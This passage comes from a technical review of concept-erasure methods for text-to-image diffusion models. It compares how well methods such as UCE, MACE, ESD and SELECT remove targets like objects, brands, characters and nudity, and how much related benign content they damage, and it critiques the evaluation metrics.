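| SuPLoRA | 4.2% | 7.5% | 65.0% | 83.4% | 26.1 |

Of these methods, SuPLoRA is the best at preserving the objects that should stay, and it removes more objects than MACE. But its losses are still large, with the classifier no longer recognising about a third of the pictures of objects that weren't meant to be removed. Recognition was even lower, at 61.5%, in a separate test of the same method.

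Longer lists made this worse for both methods. The next table shows how often the classifier recognised the objects that should stay:

| Erased concepts | MACE | SuPLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| 10 objects and 10 celebrities | 81.3% | 87.0% |
| 20 objects | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| 20 objects and 20 celebrities | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| The full benchmark | 50.6% | 65.0% |

MACE's score on objects fell by almost 12 percentage points when it was used to remove ten celebrities as well as ten objects. Celebrities and objects have little in common, so a developer can't assume that unrelated targets won't interfere with each other.

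The hierarchy may not explain SuPLoRA's results. When Tu and colleagues gave each target its own LoRA instead of grouping them, recognition of the other concepts fell only from 72.9% to 72.5%, averaged over objects and celebrities. Grouping mainly saved space, reducing the LoRAs from 28.5 MB to 7 MB. The groups were also uneven in size. Nine of the 30 objects were birds and five were mammals, but eight of the 14 object groups had only one member, such as "space shuttle" under "airplane".

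Choosing B carefully also made only a small difference. The CLIP score for the parents was 25.2 with an ordinary LoRA, 26.1 with a frozen random B, and 26.2 with the carefully chosen one. Random directions probably work so well because a handful of them in a 768-dimensional space will be nearly perpendicular to any given concept.

The CLIP score for parent concepts also can't show whether prompts for a parent still produce its erased members. A picture of a macaw fits the prompt "bird" well, so it would count as a success even if macaws had been erased.

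### Choosing what to draw instead

Each member of a category also needs an anchor, and the choice of anchor affects more than what the model draws instead. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested this by varying the anchor while keeping the erasure method fixed. It compared five types of anchor for each of ten targets, including Mickey Mouse, Pikachu, an ambulance and a knife.

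The table gives their averages over the ten targets, with the anchors for Mickey Mouse as examples. Suppression is the relative drop in the measured response to the target, not the share of pictures without it. Damage is the relative drop in the measured response to concepts that should remain.

| Type of anchor | Examples for Mickey Mouse | Suppression | Damage to neighbours | Damage to a wide range of concepts |
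|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with the target | "Cartoon mouse" | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Looks similar | "Minnie Mouse", "mouse" | 10.1% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Generic or empty | "Cartoon character", no text | 12.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Sibling | "Donald Duck", "Bugs Bunny" | 15.5% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Unrelated | "Ambulance", "knife" | 25.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

An anchor too close to the target leaves much of the target in place, because the two share the features that should disappear. An unrelated anchor suppresses the target best but does the most damage to other concepts, both close to the target and far from it. A sibling anchor belongs to the same parent category as the target but lacks the target's defining attributes. For example, Donald Duck is a Disney cartoon animal like Mickey Mouse, but the two are easy to tell apart.

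Sibling anchors had the best average on Zhang and colleagues' own trade-off score. Suppression beyond a threshold does not raise this score, which puts unrelated anchors at a disadvantage. But sibling anchors also did the least damage to neighbours per percentage point of suppression, at 0.15 points, compared with 0.18 for unrelated anchors, 0.20 for generic ones and 0.33 for overlapping ones. The lead over unrelated anchors is small, and a developer who cares mainly about suppression could reasonably prefer an unrelated anchor.

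The choice of anchor may matter most for broad concepts. Zhang and colleagues copied one cross-attention layer at a time from an edited model into the original to measure how much of the erasure each layer caused. For celebrities, a single layer out of 16 accounted for 72% of the effect on average, compared with 26% for objects. When the effect was spread across more layers, more of the target tended to survive across different anchors, although the correlation was modest. Erasing "dog" involved more layers and was more sensitive to the anchor than erasing "corgi". If this holds in general, the name of a whole category will be harder to erase reliably than the name of one member.

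SELECT automates the search for a sibling. For the target "Spider-Man", it works roughly like this:

1. A language model suggests other superheroes, leaving out synonyms and variants of Spider-Man.
2. A second language model estimates how strongly each candidate calls up words associated with the target, such as "web". If the average probability of these words is 0.20 for Spider-Man and 0.05 for Batman, Batman's ratio is 0.25. SELECT keeps the candidates with the lowest ratios.
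3. The software puts each remaining candidate into prompts written for Spider-Man and measures perplexity, which is low when a sentence seems natural to a language model. If a prompt has a perplexity of 40 with Spider-Man and 50 with Batman, Batman scores 40 / 50 = 0.8. The candidate with the highest average becomes the anchor.
4. The best of the other candidates go on a retention list, which the erasure method must leave unchanged.

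The numbers in this example are invented, but the result is real. To erase Spider-Man, SELECT chose Batman as the anchor and put Iron Man, Superman, Wonder Woman, the Flash and Aquaman on the retention list. With SPEED as the erasure method, CLIP no longer recognised Spider-Man in any of the pictures, but still recognised the neighbouring heroes in 98.4% of the pictures meant to show them. CLIP still recognised Spider-Man in 18.5% of pictures when the anchor was "ground", and in 37.5% when it was an empty text.

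Across nine targets, the target still appeared in an average of 0.5% of pictures with SELECT, 35.6% with "ground" as a fixed anchor and 45.9% with an empty text. But "ground" is a strange replacement for a superhero or a cat, and a generic anchor such as "superhero" would have made a fairer comparison. The runs with fixed anchors also protected five random concepts instead of the target's neighbours.

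This result is good for a single character but nearly useless for the category "copyrighted characters", because SELECT replaced a Marvel character with one from DC Comics and marked five more for preservation. A developer who wants to block the whole category would have to exclude every sibling on the blocked list, which would leave few famous superheroes. The natural replacement for Mickey, an ordinary cartoon mouse, is the type of anchor that suppresses the target least.

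Zhang and colleagues ran into this conflict when they erased 100 celebrities at once. A celebrity's siblings were often on the list of people to erase, so the team replaced the individual retention lists with a single list of 100 other people to protect. With MACE, SELECT's anchors reduced recognition of the erased celebrities from 2.5% to 1.6%, but recognition of the others also fell, from 79.0% to 76.9%. The gain was much clearer with SPEED, where recognition of the erased celebrities fell from 24.2% to 12.7% and recognition of the others fell by less than one percentage point.

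### Logos, a category that cuts across products

Superheroes resemble each other, but the things that carry a logo may have nothing else in common. Coca-Cola's name, for example, appears on bottles, lorries and T-shirts. A developer who blocks logos wants to keep these objects and remove only the brand, meaning both the logo and the trade dress, which trademark law can also protect.

Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025), in *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, define this as a task of its own. Let h(x) be 1 if the picture x contains the target and 0 if it does not. Unlearning, in their definition, means that the edited model satisfies

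p_new(x | prompt) ≈ 0 if h(x) = 1, and p_new(x | prompt) ≈ p(x | prompt) otherwise

This specifies which pictures must go but not what should replace them. Unbranding adds a function ψ that turns a branded picture x into an unbranded one. The result must satisfy h(ψ(x)) = 0 and otherwise stay as similar to x as possible. If the original model would draw a running shoe with a swoosh, the edited model should draw the same shoe without it. Malarz and colleagues prepared their illustrations of successful unbranding by hand with Google's Gemini, because no erasure method produced such pictures reliably.

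Malarz and colleagues' benchmark has 1,759 prompts for 12 brands: Emirates, Singapore Airlines, BMW, Mercedes, Audi, Coca-Cola, Monster, McDonald's, Adidas, Nike, Puma and Apple. For each brand, about 50 prompts mention it by name, as in "BMW car", and up to 100 more only hint at it, as in "German car". The team kept a prompt only if the brand was visible in a test picture, so the results don't show how often logos appear in ordinary use.

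A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, classifies each picture as one of the 12 brands or "no brand". Brand presence is the share of pictures classified as the intended brand. It averaged 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.62 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.73 for FLUX.1-dev. The increase was largest for sportswear. Puma rose from 0.36 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.96 in FLUX.1-dev, probably because older models garble small shapes and lettering. Emirates was already at 0.93 in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

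Malarz and colleagues tested whether a car's brand can be recognized without its logo by painting over the round badge in 99 generated pictures of BMWs. Qwen3-VL chose BMW for all 99, as it had when the badges were visible, and its reasoning for one example cited the double grille and the headlights. This is good evidence that shape can identify a brand, though the model had only three carmakers to choose from. Pictures of other makes with similar grilles would have been a harder test.

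Qwen3-VL also reports brands where there are none, choosing one of the 12 brands for 21% of pictures from generic prompts. Some of the brand presence measured after an edit may therefore be the evaluator's mistake, especially if the edited model draws a plain sports shoe that looks like a Nike. Malarz and colleagues write that Qwen3-VL made far fewer such mistakes than the detectors they had trained on hand-labelled logos and shapes, but their own table gives those detectors a rate of 14%. The detectors' overall accuracy was much lower, at 54% compared with 91% for Qwen3-VL. The 91% is itself puzzling, because half of the test pictures were supposed to be unbranded, and with false alarms on 21% of those, accuracy could not exceed 89%.

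The benchmark combines brand presence B with fidelity S, a rating of how well the edited picture matches the original apart from the branding:

U = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1 − B)

These are some of the results:

| Model | Method | Brand presence | Fidelity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ESD-x | 23.7% | 43.5% | 59.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | MACE | 20.8% | 10.7% | 45.0% |
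| Stable Diffusion XL | UCE | 32.0% | 65.9% | 66.95% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Negative prompt | 57.8% | 69.8% | 56.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | ESD-u | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | EraseAnything | 57.7% | 71.2% | 56.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | ESD-x | 18.2% | 13.7% | 47.8% |

UCE has the best combined score of any method on any model, at 66.95%. It reduced brand presence from 53.7% to 32.0% of pictures. On FLUX.1-dev, the only method with a brand presence below 50% also destroyed most of the picture.

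The combined score is a poor guide to which method is best. ESD-u removed every brand by generating images unrelated to the originals, yet it scored 50%, more than MACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An unedited model would outscore every method because its images match the originals perfectly. Unedited Stable Diffusion XL, with a brand presence of 53.7%, would score 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 46.3% = 73.1%.

A harmonic mean of S and 1 − B would work better, because it is low whenever either value is low. ESD-u would then score 0%, the unedited model 63% and UCE 67%. This would put UCE slightly above the unedited model, which seems a fair description of its results.

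The fidelity scale is also stricter than most users would be, giving only 4 to 6 points out of 10 to a different object of the same kind. Someone who asked for a German car and got a convincing unbranded saloon would probably be satisfied, but the method would lose about half the fidelity points for that image if the original showed a different car.

Malarz and colleagues also had an easier task than a developer would, because they edited a separate copy of the original model for each of the 12 brands. A product that blocks logos would need all 12 edits in a single model, along with edits for thousands of other brands.

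## What models still produce and what they lose after erasure

Researchers who propose an erasure method usually test it on a few targets with short prompts. Several teams have since compared the published methods on far more prompts, and all found that the models still produced some of the erased content and lost some content they should have kept. The amounts vary widely with the target, the wording of the prompts and the detector.

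### Cups, wine glasses and red birds

Saha and colleagues turned their tree of everyday objects, with its 5,056 prompts, into a benchmark called SEE, short for Side Effect Evaluation. They applied six methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4: UCE, RECE, MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn and SPM, which adds small trainable adapters to the U-Net. Target accuracy is the share of pictures for erase-set prompts in which a verifier still finds the erased concept. Preserve accuracy is the share of pictures for all other prompts that show what the prompt names. With CLIP as the verifier, the results were:

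| Method | Target accuracy (lower is better) | Preserve accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |

The method that removed the target most thoroughly still left it in almost a quarter of the images, and the method that least affected other content reduced performance on it by 25 percentage points.

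Edited models usually stopped drawing a concept when the prompt used its plain name, but still drew it when the prompt used a variant. Models with "bird" erased, for example, no longer drew "a bird" but still drew "a red bird". Among the concepts that erasure was supposed to preserve, those close to the target lost the most accuracy. Erasing "cup" with the four methods in that test lowered accuracy for cups from 92% to between 8% and 10%, and for wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Some losses are harder to explain by resemblance. For example, models with "large bed" erased had trouble drawing a red clock.

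Results also vary widely by target. RECE left 23% on average, but 68% to 73% when the target was a car, a couch or a teddy bear. Saha and colleagues list forks, beds and toasters as the easiest objects to erase, but the unedited model drew them in only 37% to 38% of pictures, so there was less to remove.

These losses are much larger than those in the MACE paper, where most methods kept the other nine classes above 97%. The prompts may explain part of the gap, since SEE includes requests such as "a small red wooden cup". The unedited model handled such prompts, so the edits must have caused the damage, but a test with prompts that use only plain names could easily miss it.

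### Erasing "vehicle" and asking for a bicycle

Erasing the name of a superclass did very little to its members. Saha and colleagues erased each of the 11 superclass names and then prompted for members, such as "a bicycle" or "a large pizza". CLIP sorted the pictures, with the superclass names as labels. The table gives the share that it still assigned to the erased superclass:

| Erased superclass | No erasure | Six methods, lowest to highest |
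|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% |
| Outdoor | 91.0% | 88.9–93.3% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% |
| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4–97.0% |
| Appliance | 91.0% | 87.8–91.0% |
| Sports | 88.3% | 81.0–84.8% |
| Electronic | 86.0% | 78.6–81.2% |
| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4–81.6% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% |

In seven superclasses, every method stayed above 80%. (The paper's introduction gives six and its results section gives eight, but its figures support seven.) Comparison with the unedited model is more informative than the 80% threshold. Erasing "vehicle" lowered the share by at most four percentage points, and for outdoor objects and animals, several edited models scored slightly higher than the original.

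"Kitchen" and "indoor" fell the most, by 24 to 36 points. Both labels name places, while most of the others name kinds of things. A model that can no longer draw kitchens might still draw a good fork on a plain background, and CLIP would be less likely to label that image "kitchen". If so, even these drops overstate how many forks and spoons disappeared.

Judging by the vehicle result, a developer who tries to block firearms by erasing only the word "firearm" would probably leave the model able to generate most pistols and rifles.

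### Wooden birds

If someone erases "bench" from a model and a user asks for "a wooden bench and a bird", the word "wooden" no longer has an object to describe, and the model may draw a wooden bird. Saha and colleagues call this attribute leakage. In their CLIP-based measurements, the other object took on the erasure target's attribute in 35% of pictures from the unedited model. After erasure, this rose to between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM).

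The attention maps fit this explanation, since attention for the word "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird. Sizes leaked more than colours or materials, but sizes are hard to judge. If the couch is missing from a picture of "a large couch and a donut", the donut may look large only because it fills more of the frame.

In an unedited model, attention for the target's own word is concentrated where the object appears and scattered when the object is missing. In the edited models, attention instead stayed concentrated when erasure worked and scattered over the background when the couch or horse still appeared.

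### One variant at a time

Each object in SEE has 63 variants with attributes, from "small couch" to "large blue metallic couch". If a model can still draw some of these after "couch" is erased, a developer could erase all the variants too. When Saha and colleagues erased them in a single edit, the models still drew couches and teddy bears. When they erased the variants one after another, none of the models drew a teddy bear, though RECE and MACE still produced something like a couch.

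The comparison used target accuracy, which doesn't measure what else the models lost. Wu and colleagues found that long series of edits with UCE or RECE erased almost everything the models were meant to keep. The advantage of erasing concepts one at a time may therefore come partly from general damage to the model.

### Cats, kittens and tigers

SEE measures closeness by text vectors and by attributes. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Google, introduced EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts. They sorted neighbours by how they relate to the target. Some neighbours look like the target, as a tiger does when the target is "cat", and some are artists with a similar style. Others belong to the same class, like guppies and goldfish, or are often paired with the target, like the sun and the moon.

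Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote more than ten prompts per concept. The team generated ten pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion and had CLIP name the result. One of the five methods was Receler, which trains a small adapter against difficult prompts. These are the recognition rates for the first kind of neighbour, averaged over ten targets:

| Method | Target | Synonyms of the target | Lookalikes |
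|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |

Erasing "cat" should also erase "kitten" and "tabby", but every method removed synonyms less thoroughly than the target itself. UCE preserved nearly all lookalikes, such as tigers, but left the most target content. The other four methods each lost about 20 points on lookalikes but differed widely in how much of the target they removed, with ESD removing relatively little.

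Erasure damaged artists' styles more. Recognition of similar artists fell from 69% to 61% with UCE, to 27% with AdvUnlearn and to 23% with Receler. Receler also cut recognition of neighbouring concepts in the same class, such as guppies, from 92% to 37%.

A model may still produce related concepts after erasure, but the images can be worse. Amara and colleagues describe animals with misaligned body parts, cropped objects and a general lack of sharpness. After they erased "cat", related concepts' score on an automatic measure of visible flaws, where higher is better, fell from 88 to between 72 and 75. Eleven people who compared pairs of images of non-target concepts also preferred the unedited model.

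When Amara and colleagues added the cat's neighbours, such as tigers and panthers, to the preserve list one at a time, pictures of those animals improved but did not fully recover, and the erased cat gradually reappeared. The two-dimensional example for UCE shows the same conflict, and *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) treats such entanglement as a general limit on erasure. Results were more encouraging when a concept was erased together with its paraphrases, which gave a flaw score of 78, compared with 72 for the concept alone and 71 when the extra targets were unrelated.

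### Pikachu and bananas

The closest evidence on copyrighted characters comes from *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024). They tested 33 targets: ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse and Pikachu, and three kinds of unsafe content. A language model wrote about 10,000 varied prompts for each target. To measure collateral removal, they took the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to the target, generated ten pictures of each, and counted how many correctly showed what the word describes.

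These are the averages for the ten pieces of intellectual property, on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Method | Target still drawn | Neighbours drawn correctly | FID on general captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 68.3% | 57.8% | 13.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 34.9% | 52.5% | 15.9 |
| Concept ablation | 33.0% | 55.2% | 13.2 |
| Selective Amnesia | 16.3% | 19.9% | 26.3 |
| MACE | 5.0% | 38.3% | 13.0 |
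| ESD | 4.7% | 32.9% | 14.0 |
| UCE | 3.4% | 50.3% | 14.1 |
| Receler | 2.6% | 37.1% | 16.3 |

UCE removed almost all of the target content in under a minute of computation, and scores for neighbouring concepts fell by only seven or eight points. The detector was about 83% accurate on a set of Disney characters, so the difference between 2.6% and 5.0% means little, but the fall from 68% is far too large to be a detector error. With concept ablation, the target still appeared in a third of the pictures, about half as often as with the unedited model. That is disappointing for a method whose best-known examples are erasing Grumpy Cat and Snoopy.

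The same methods did badly at removing unsafe content. UCE reduced it only from 64.7% to 60.3%, and no method got it below 27%. Moon and colleagues suspect that such themes are hard to remove because many words can produce them.

The language of a prompt also affects how well erasure works. After concept ablation, celebrities appeared in 2% of pictures from English prompts, but in 13% from translations of those prompts into five other European languages.

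In a case study, erasing Pikachu also made the model worse at drawing bananas, lemons and yellow birds, presumably because Pikachu is yellow. The unedited model drew eight good bananas out of ten. It drew six after erasure with UCE, four with MACE, two with ESD and one with Receler. Some of the bananas drawn after MACE had the wrong colour. With only ten pictures per word, the drop from eight to six could easily be chance, but the drop to one is unlikely to be.

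Mickey Mouse also fell from nine out of ten to three with ESD and to none with Receler. A developer who wants to block every famous character might welcome that loss, but it would be a lucky side effect, and the same edit also removes the bananas.

These benchmarks test only neighbours chosen in advance, usually because they resemble the target, so they can miss damage elsewhere. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, propose erasing each concept in a set from a separate copy of the model, then using each copy to generate all the other concepts. In their examples, erasing George W. Bush damaged pictures of Tony Blair but not of Arnold Schwarzenegger, and erasing one breed of dog damaged pictures of the Affenpinscher but not of the Australian Cattle Dog. They found that such patterns were not random.

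### Nudity, violence and horror

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied three broad themes in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They combined four collections of prompts, including I2P, and generated 8,015 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three people labelled every image, and 42% were unsafe. The team chose a question-answering vision model as its automatic detector because it agreed best with these labels.

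Their main measure is the erasure proportion,

EP = (N_original − N) / N_original

where N counts the images in which the detector still finds the theme. If the original model produces 200 such images and the edited one 50, EP is 75%. It is negative when erasure makes things worse.

The team first erased all three themes at once with 14 keywords, from "nudity" and "weapons" to "disturbing". These are six of the 13 methods and settings in the comparison:

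| Method | Unsafe images removed | FID on general captions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, max | 91.8% | 33.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.6% | 22.2 |
| SalUn | 64.0% | 24.7 |
| MACE | 33.5% | 51.2 |
| UCE | 26.1% | 33.7 |
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 17.8 |

Steering did better than most weight edits, and even a plain negative prompt removed 72%. ESD-u had the best FID of all the methods, as expected for an edit that had almost no effect.

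ESD was much more effective in the figures that Cai and colleagues took from the TRCE paper, cutting flagged I2P images by about two thirds. Chen and colleagues used each method's recommended general settings and suspect that fine-tuning methods need separate tuning for each target. Results also vary by theme. With "nudity" as the only keyword, ESD-u removed 72% of nude images on I2P. With short keyword lists, it removed 15% for violence and 7% for horror.

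After erasure with MACE, the detector labelled about 14% more I2P images as horror. The increase may come from damaged pictures, because "distorted face" was one of the detector's keywords for horror.

Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment that bears directly on weapons, using one keyword at a time as a negative prompt and checking prompts about related words. "Violence" removed 70% of the flagged images from prompts about weapons, while "weapons" removed all of them. "Weapons" removed only 13% of the flagged images from prompts about violence. The broad word therefore covered the narrower one fairly well, unlike "vehicle" in SEE. But the experiment steered generation without changing the model's weights, and the percentages imply only 15 to 20 images behind each one. It also concerned pictures of weapons, not usable designs.

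Erasing nudity can also remove ordinary body parts. For each method, Chen and colleagues compared the reduction in exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals with the reduction in feet, armpits and bellies. Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting was the most selective, with a gap of only 12 percentage points. SalUn reduced the ordinary parts by six points more than the explicit ones. Its training uses unsafe images, and the team thinks it learned to associate the whole body with nudity.

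In the same study, Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training-data filter Stability AI had loosened, produced only 2% fewer unsafe images than version 1.4. The filter was never meant to catch violence or horror, but even nudity fell by only 4%.

### Two objects in one picture

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, asked whether a model without nudity can still follow a harmless prompt such as "a green banana and a brown dog". They tested 17 edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on T2I-CompBench++, which covers colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects. They also took 200 I2P prompts that lead to nudity and had a language model write a harmless version of each, so that "a naked man" became "a man". The last two columns show the change relative to the unedited model:

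| Method | Nudity removed | FID | Harmless versions of the prompts | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0% | 17.9 | – | – |
| SPM | 59.0% | 18.0 | −2.9% | +0.4% |
| UCE | 93.5% | 18.2 | −1.8% | +1.2% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 18.3 | −14.7% | 0.0% |
| ESD | 93.0% | 18.0 | −9.2% | −10.5% |
| MACE | 89.5% | 18.8 | −36.6% | −16.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 18.5 | −64.5% | −36.6% |
| SalUn | 100% | 23.0 | −74.4% | −48.2% |
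| EraseDiff | 100% | 73.1 | −92.7% | −83.7% |

AdvUnlearn removed all nudity in this test but also lost most of its ability to draw the harmless counterparts. On a second benchmark, GenEval, it drew single objects as reliably as the original model (93% of the time), but it drew two objects in only 20% of pictures, down from 35%. Testing only prompts with one object would have missed this decline.

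Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that effective removal consistently damages composition, although in their own results UCE and ACE both removed over 90% of nudity without lowering the average composition score. That average includes gains on shape and texture, which offset falls of 22% and 31% on object placement. Even the unedited model positioned objects correctly in only about 3% of GenEval pictures, so a reported fall of 38% on that measure is a drop from about 3% to about 2%.

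Chen and colleagues found that UCE removed between 49% and 65% of nudity on the full I2P collection, depending on the keywords. This is lower than UCE's 93.5%, but the two teams used different prompts and counting methods.

### Why the usual scores look healthy

AdvUnlearn's FID was only slightly worse than the unedited model's (18.5 against 17.9). In Moon and colleagues' tests on celebrities, MACE had a slightly better FID than the original model (13.0 against 13.2), but the share of correct pictures of neighbours halved from 48% to 24%.

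The first reason is that averaging over many captions dilutes a large drop on a few of them. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 general captions mention donkeys, and that an edit aimed at horses lowers the CLIP score on those 50 from 26 to 16, which is roughly the difference between an image that matches its caption and one that doesn't. The average over all captions drops by only 50 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.05, from 26.00 to 25.95.

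FID dilutes the loss in a similar way. It converts every picture to a feature vector and compares the two sets by their means μ and covariances Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

If only the 50 donkey pictures change, the mean vector moves just 0.5% as far as those pictures did on average.

FID also doesn't measure whether pictures match their prompts, so it would stay the same if the pictures were shuffled and every caption had the wrong one. A model that draws a realistic cow whenever a user asks for a donkey would score almost as well on FID as one that draws the donkey. The CLIP score compares each picture with its prompt, but a picture of a banana and a dog can still score well when their colours are swapped.

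Accuracy on "other classes" has a different weakness, which is that those classes may have little in common with the erased one. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) uses the field's customary ten objects, including a church, a golf ball, a chain saw, a parachute and a French horn. After churches are erased, a model could still produce the other nine objects but no longer produce temples. The English springer is the only dog among the ten, so the test can't show whether erasing it also affects other breeds.

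### Old models and current ones

All five benchmarks use versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. Saha and colleagues repeated their test on versions 1.5 and 2.1 with four of the six methods, and every average came within about one percentage point of the result for 1.4. This supports the original result, but all three versions share the same basic design.

Newer comparisons often still use the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, September 2026) provides a common test library with twelve methods. The library targets Stable Diffusion 1.4, except for one method that uses a closely related variant, and leaves version 2 and Stable Diffusion XL to future work.

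On Stable Diffusion 3, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a mean erasure rate of 96.8% for its own method, CeFlune, with the CLIP score falling only from 25.4 to 24.8. SalUn reached 92.8% with no loss in CLIP score, which is surprising given its collapse on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ConceptPrune erased slightly more than CeFlune, but its CLIP score was almost ten points lower. These scores are general, so they can't show whether neighbouring concepts survived.

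FLUX has been studied more, mostly with adapted methods. *Differential Vector Erasure* compares ESD, UCE, MACE and several others on FLUX.1-dev and measures accuracy on unrelated concepts as well as on the target. *GEM* had to leave out some methods as incompatible, including Receler, one of the most thorough on the older models. The *GEM* team chose new layers to train for ESD and concept ablation, so a poor score for either could come from that choice as much as from the original method. Malarz and colleagues tested brand removal on FLUX.1-dev and also found methods that either left the brand or spoiled the picture.

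Zheng and colleagues' removal of ten objects from Z-Image is still the best evidence that erasure need not ruin composition in a newer model, though they did not test concepts closely related to the erased objects.

Computing demands are one reason for the gap. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (2025) reports erasing Van Gogh's style and nudity from Stable Diffusion 3 and experimenting with a small FLUX model, but the available graphics cards could not handle Qwen-Image, a larger open model. A full run of the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* takes 16,000 prompts for each of 33 targets, and each target needs its own edited model.

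## Why erasure damages related benign content

Erasing a concept usually also makes a model worse at drawing benign content, especially content close to the target. Better methods might prevent this damage, or it might follow from how a model represents concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, published in September 2026, argues that some damage is unavoidable and supports this with a proof and tests of thirteen methods.

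### How much of one concept belongs to another

The argument concerns the network's activations during image generation. The researchers recorded the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net at step 25 of 50. Averaging this output over all positions in the image gives a single vector, written Φ(p) for the prompt p. A concept's activation region is the set of these vectors for all prompts that make the model draw the concept. The horse region includes the vectors for both "a horse in a field" and "a jockey at the racetrack", because the model draws a horse for the second prompt even though the word "horse" isn't in it.

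Two regions can overlap. If some donkey prompts produce nearly the same activations as horse prompts, an edit that changes what the network does there will affect both animals. The overlap coefficient κ measures how much of the target's region this concerns:

κ = volume of the target's region shared with other concepts / volume of the target's region

Because scattered points have no volume, each region is widened by a small radius before the regions are compared. κ is 0 when none of the target's region is shared and 1 when all of it is.

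Volumes in a space with hundreds of dimensions are impractical to measure, so the researchers estimated κ from samples. They wrote 50 prompt templates and filled each one with the target concept and with each of ten plausible neighbours. They kept the neighbours whose average vectors were close to the target's. They then estimated κ as the share of the target's vectors that lie about as close to a neighbour's vector as the target's vectors typically lie to each other. The estimate was 0.89 for "dog" and 0.27 for "castle".

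### The lower bound

The theorem needs two more definitions. An edit is ε-robust if, for every possible prompt, the edited model draws the target with a probability of at most ε. It achieves γ-preservation if it moves the activations of prompts for other concepts by less than γ on average. The result is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where L describes how sharply the model's pictures respond to changes in its activations. The proof has three steps:

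1. Take a prompt in the horse region, for which the original model draws a horse. After an ε-robust edit, the probability of a horse is at most ε, so it has fallen by at least 1 − ε.
2. The first assumption, Lipschitz continuity, is that this probability changes by at most L for each unit that the activations move. The activations must therefore have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. The second assumption, minimum displacement, is that the edit moves every point in the target's region by at least some distance Δ. Together they give Δ ≥ (1 − ε)/L.
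3. Other concepts share a fraction κ of that region. Their prompts move by at least Δ when they fall in the shared part, which makes the average movement at least κΔ.

The researchers estimated L at 0.174 by changing prompts, for example from "horse" to "stallion" or "castle", and comparing the resulting activations and pictures. With ε = 0.05, the target's activations have to move by at least 0.95 / 0.174 ≈ 5.5. The bound on γ is then 0.89 × 5.5 ≈ 4.9 for "dog" and 0.27 × 5.5 ≈ 1.5 for "castle". For any given ε and L, the bound for "dog" is 3.3 times as high as the bound for "castle".

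The two-dimensional example for UCE showed a similar conflict for one kind of edit, whereas this theorem covers any method that satisfies its assumptions. But the third step also assumes, in an appendix, that prompts for other concepts fall in the shared part with probability at least κ. This doesn't follow from the definition of κ, which measures a share of the target's region, not a share of the prompts for other concepts. The study's vocabulary has 64 concepts besides "dog", and only five count as its neighbours. Even if every prompt for those five fell in the dog region, they would make up only 8% of all prompts, far below the 89% the assumption requires. The bound is therefore much more plausible for damage to close neighbours than for average damage across everything else the model can draw.

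The definition of ε is also very strict, because a single prompt that still reliably produces a horse puts ε close to 1. The bound then requires almost no damage, so the theorem constrains perfect erasure more than it constrains methods that still let some prompts produce the concept.

### Thirteen methods on five targets

The researchers erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from separate copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them with four kinds of prompt. Direct prompts named the target, indirect prompts used only words that often accompany it in captions (such as "jockey" and "saddle" for horses), and the other two kinds named either neighbours or unrelated controls such as a cactus. CLIP labelled each picture with one of 65 concepts. The neighbour score is the edited model's accuracy on neighbours as a percentage of the unedited model's, and the control score is the same measure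 for unrelated concepts.

These are averages over the five targets for some of the methods:

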